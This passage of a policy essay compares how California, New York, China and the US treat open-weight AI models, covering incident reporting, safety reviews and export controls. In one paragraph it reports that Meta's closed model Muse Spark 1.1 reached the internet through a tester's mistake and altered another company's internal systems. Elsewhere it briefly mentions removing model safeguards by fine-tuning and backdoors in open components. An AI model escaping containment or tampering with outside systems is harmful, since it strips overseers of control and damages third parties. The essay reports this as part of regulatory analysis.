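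One kind of critical incident under SB 53 is unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury. This category no longer applies once a developer has published the weights, because everyone is then authorised to have them. Other categories cover catastrophic harm and loss of control, and an open-weight developer could learn of such incidents from the news or a hosting provider. It is unclear under the law whether a derivative made by someone else counts as one of the developer's models.

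New York's law closely follows California's but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. For an open-weight developer, the shorter deadline makes little difference if months pass before anyone traces an incident to its model. An earlier version of the New York bill would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law relies on disclosure, as California's does, so neither state prohibits a company from releasing a dangerous model if the company follows its own framework and reports honestly.

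### China's voluntary framework and binding rules

TC260, China's standards committee, published version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the committee had already given open models much more attention in the previous version than in the first, because Chinese developers were releasing so many of them. TC260 now lists different weaknesses for closed and open models. The developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders struggle to audit. With an open model, others can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and nobody can deliver a fix to every copy.

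央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from China's national radio, describes three layers of checks, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. None of these checks depends on how the company releases its model. An official at China's internet regulator says in the report that regular professional testing is still lacking for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards.

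The framework has no legal force, but the law scholar Wen Yuheng says in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a standard for judging companies. The interviewer notes that it also sets out prohibited behaviour in downloading and using open models. A developer can copy those prohibitions into its licence but cannot make anonymous users obey them.

China's Interim Measures apply to open and closed models alike, but *Beyond the Binary* finds that they deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with the dangers of advanced models. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a later revision of existing law created no new binding duties for AI developers. It describes the revision as part of a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a single AI act.

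So far, Chinese authorities have not stopped leading developers from publishing weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. However, Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance", which would presumably put stricter conditions on the most capable models. Since the strongest open models are Chinese, such a rule would probably have more effect than any American or European law on what the rest of the world can download.

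### Whether American reviews should include open weights

In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary programme to review the safety of AI models before release. The administration has disclosed little about it, but MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the programme apparently leaves out open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models.

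MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that publishing a model's weights does not change its risks in ordinary use. During a security test, an outside tester's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be strange for the government to review the closed version but not the open one.

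Reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and give the government the result while the developer can still hold the weights back. This is a stronger reply than MacCarthy's to the usual objection that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, for instance by fine-tuning the models or by training another model on their answers. This is true, but closed-weight developers have ways to stop such attempts.

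Another objection is to banning a model that fails. Tony Peng, a reporter MacCarthy quotes, says that weights spread around the world within minutes and that an American ban would only stop legitimate companies and researchers from using them. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on cloud services, both of which American law can reach. He compares a ban to gun control, which can work even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison applies much better to casual misuse than to misuse by a well-funded group.

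These objections mainly concern bans on models that are already public. Reviewing an American developer's model before publication avoids most of them, because no copies are circulating yet. But a small company may not be able to afford a long delay, and officials could use a review to protect favoured firms from competition. A short deadline and a published capability threshold would limit both risks. Foreign developers may decline to take part, but British and American testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights. MacCarthy adds that the United States could make safety review a condition of access to its market, which would give it more to offer in talks with China.

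### What export controls can reach

Export controls are laws that require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad, or to share them with foreigners inside the country. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department applied them to hosted models. On 12 June 2026, the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for customers worldwide. It isn't obvious that using a model on an American server counts as an export, but the order took effect at once because one company controlled all access.

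No such order could switch off GLM-5.3. American export rules also generally exclude technology that anyone can obtain without restriction. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

Khawam argues that controls can still work after publication if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Hosting platforms and cloud companies are the obvious candidates, since the largest models need expensive servers. Lawfare reports proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table". KrASIA's *Why open weight AI is the new frontier in the US China tech race* reports that the administration had also floated a ban on Chinese open-weight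 models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

Such a ban would restrict models by country of origin rather than by how dangerous they are. An American school could lose access to a harmless Chinese translation model, while an equally capable American model with weak safeguards stayed on the same platform. The ban would also deprive American defenders of tools such as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used during the July break-in, while attackers elsewhere could keep using them. If the aim is to reduce misuse, it makes more sense to restrict hosting of a particular model that has failed a published test, whichever country it comes from.
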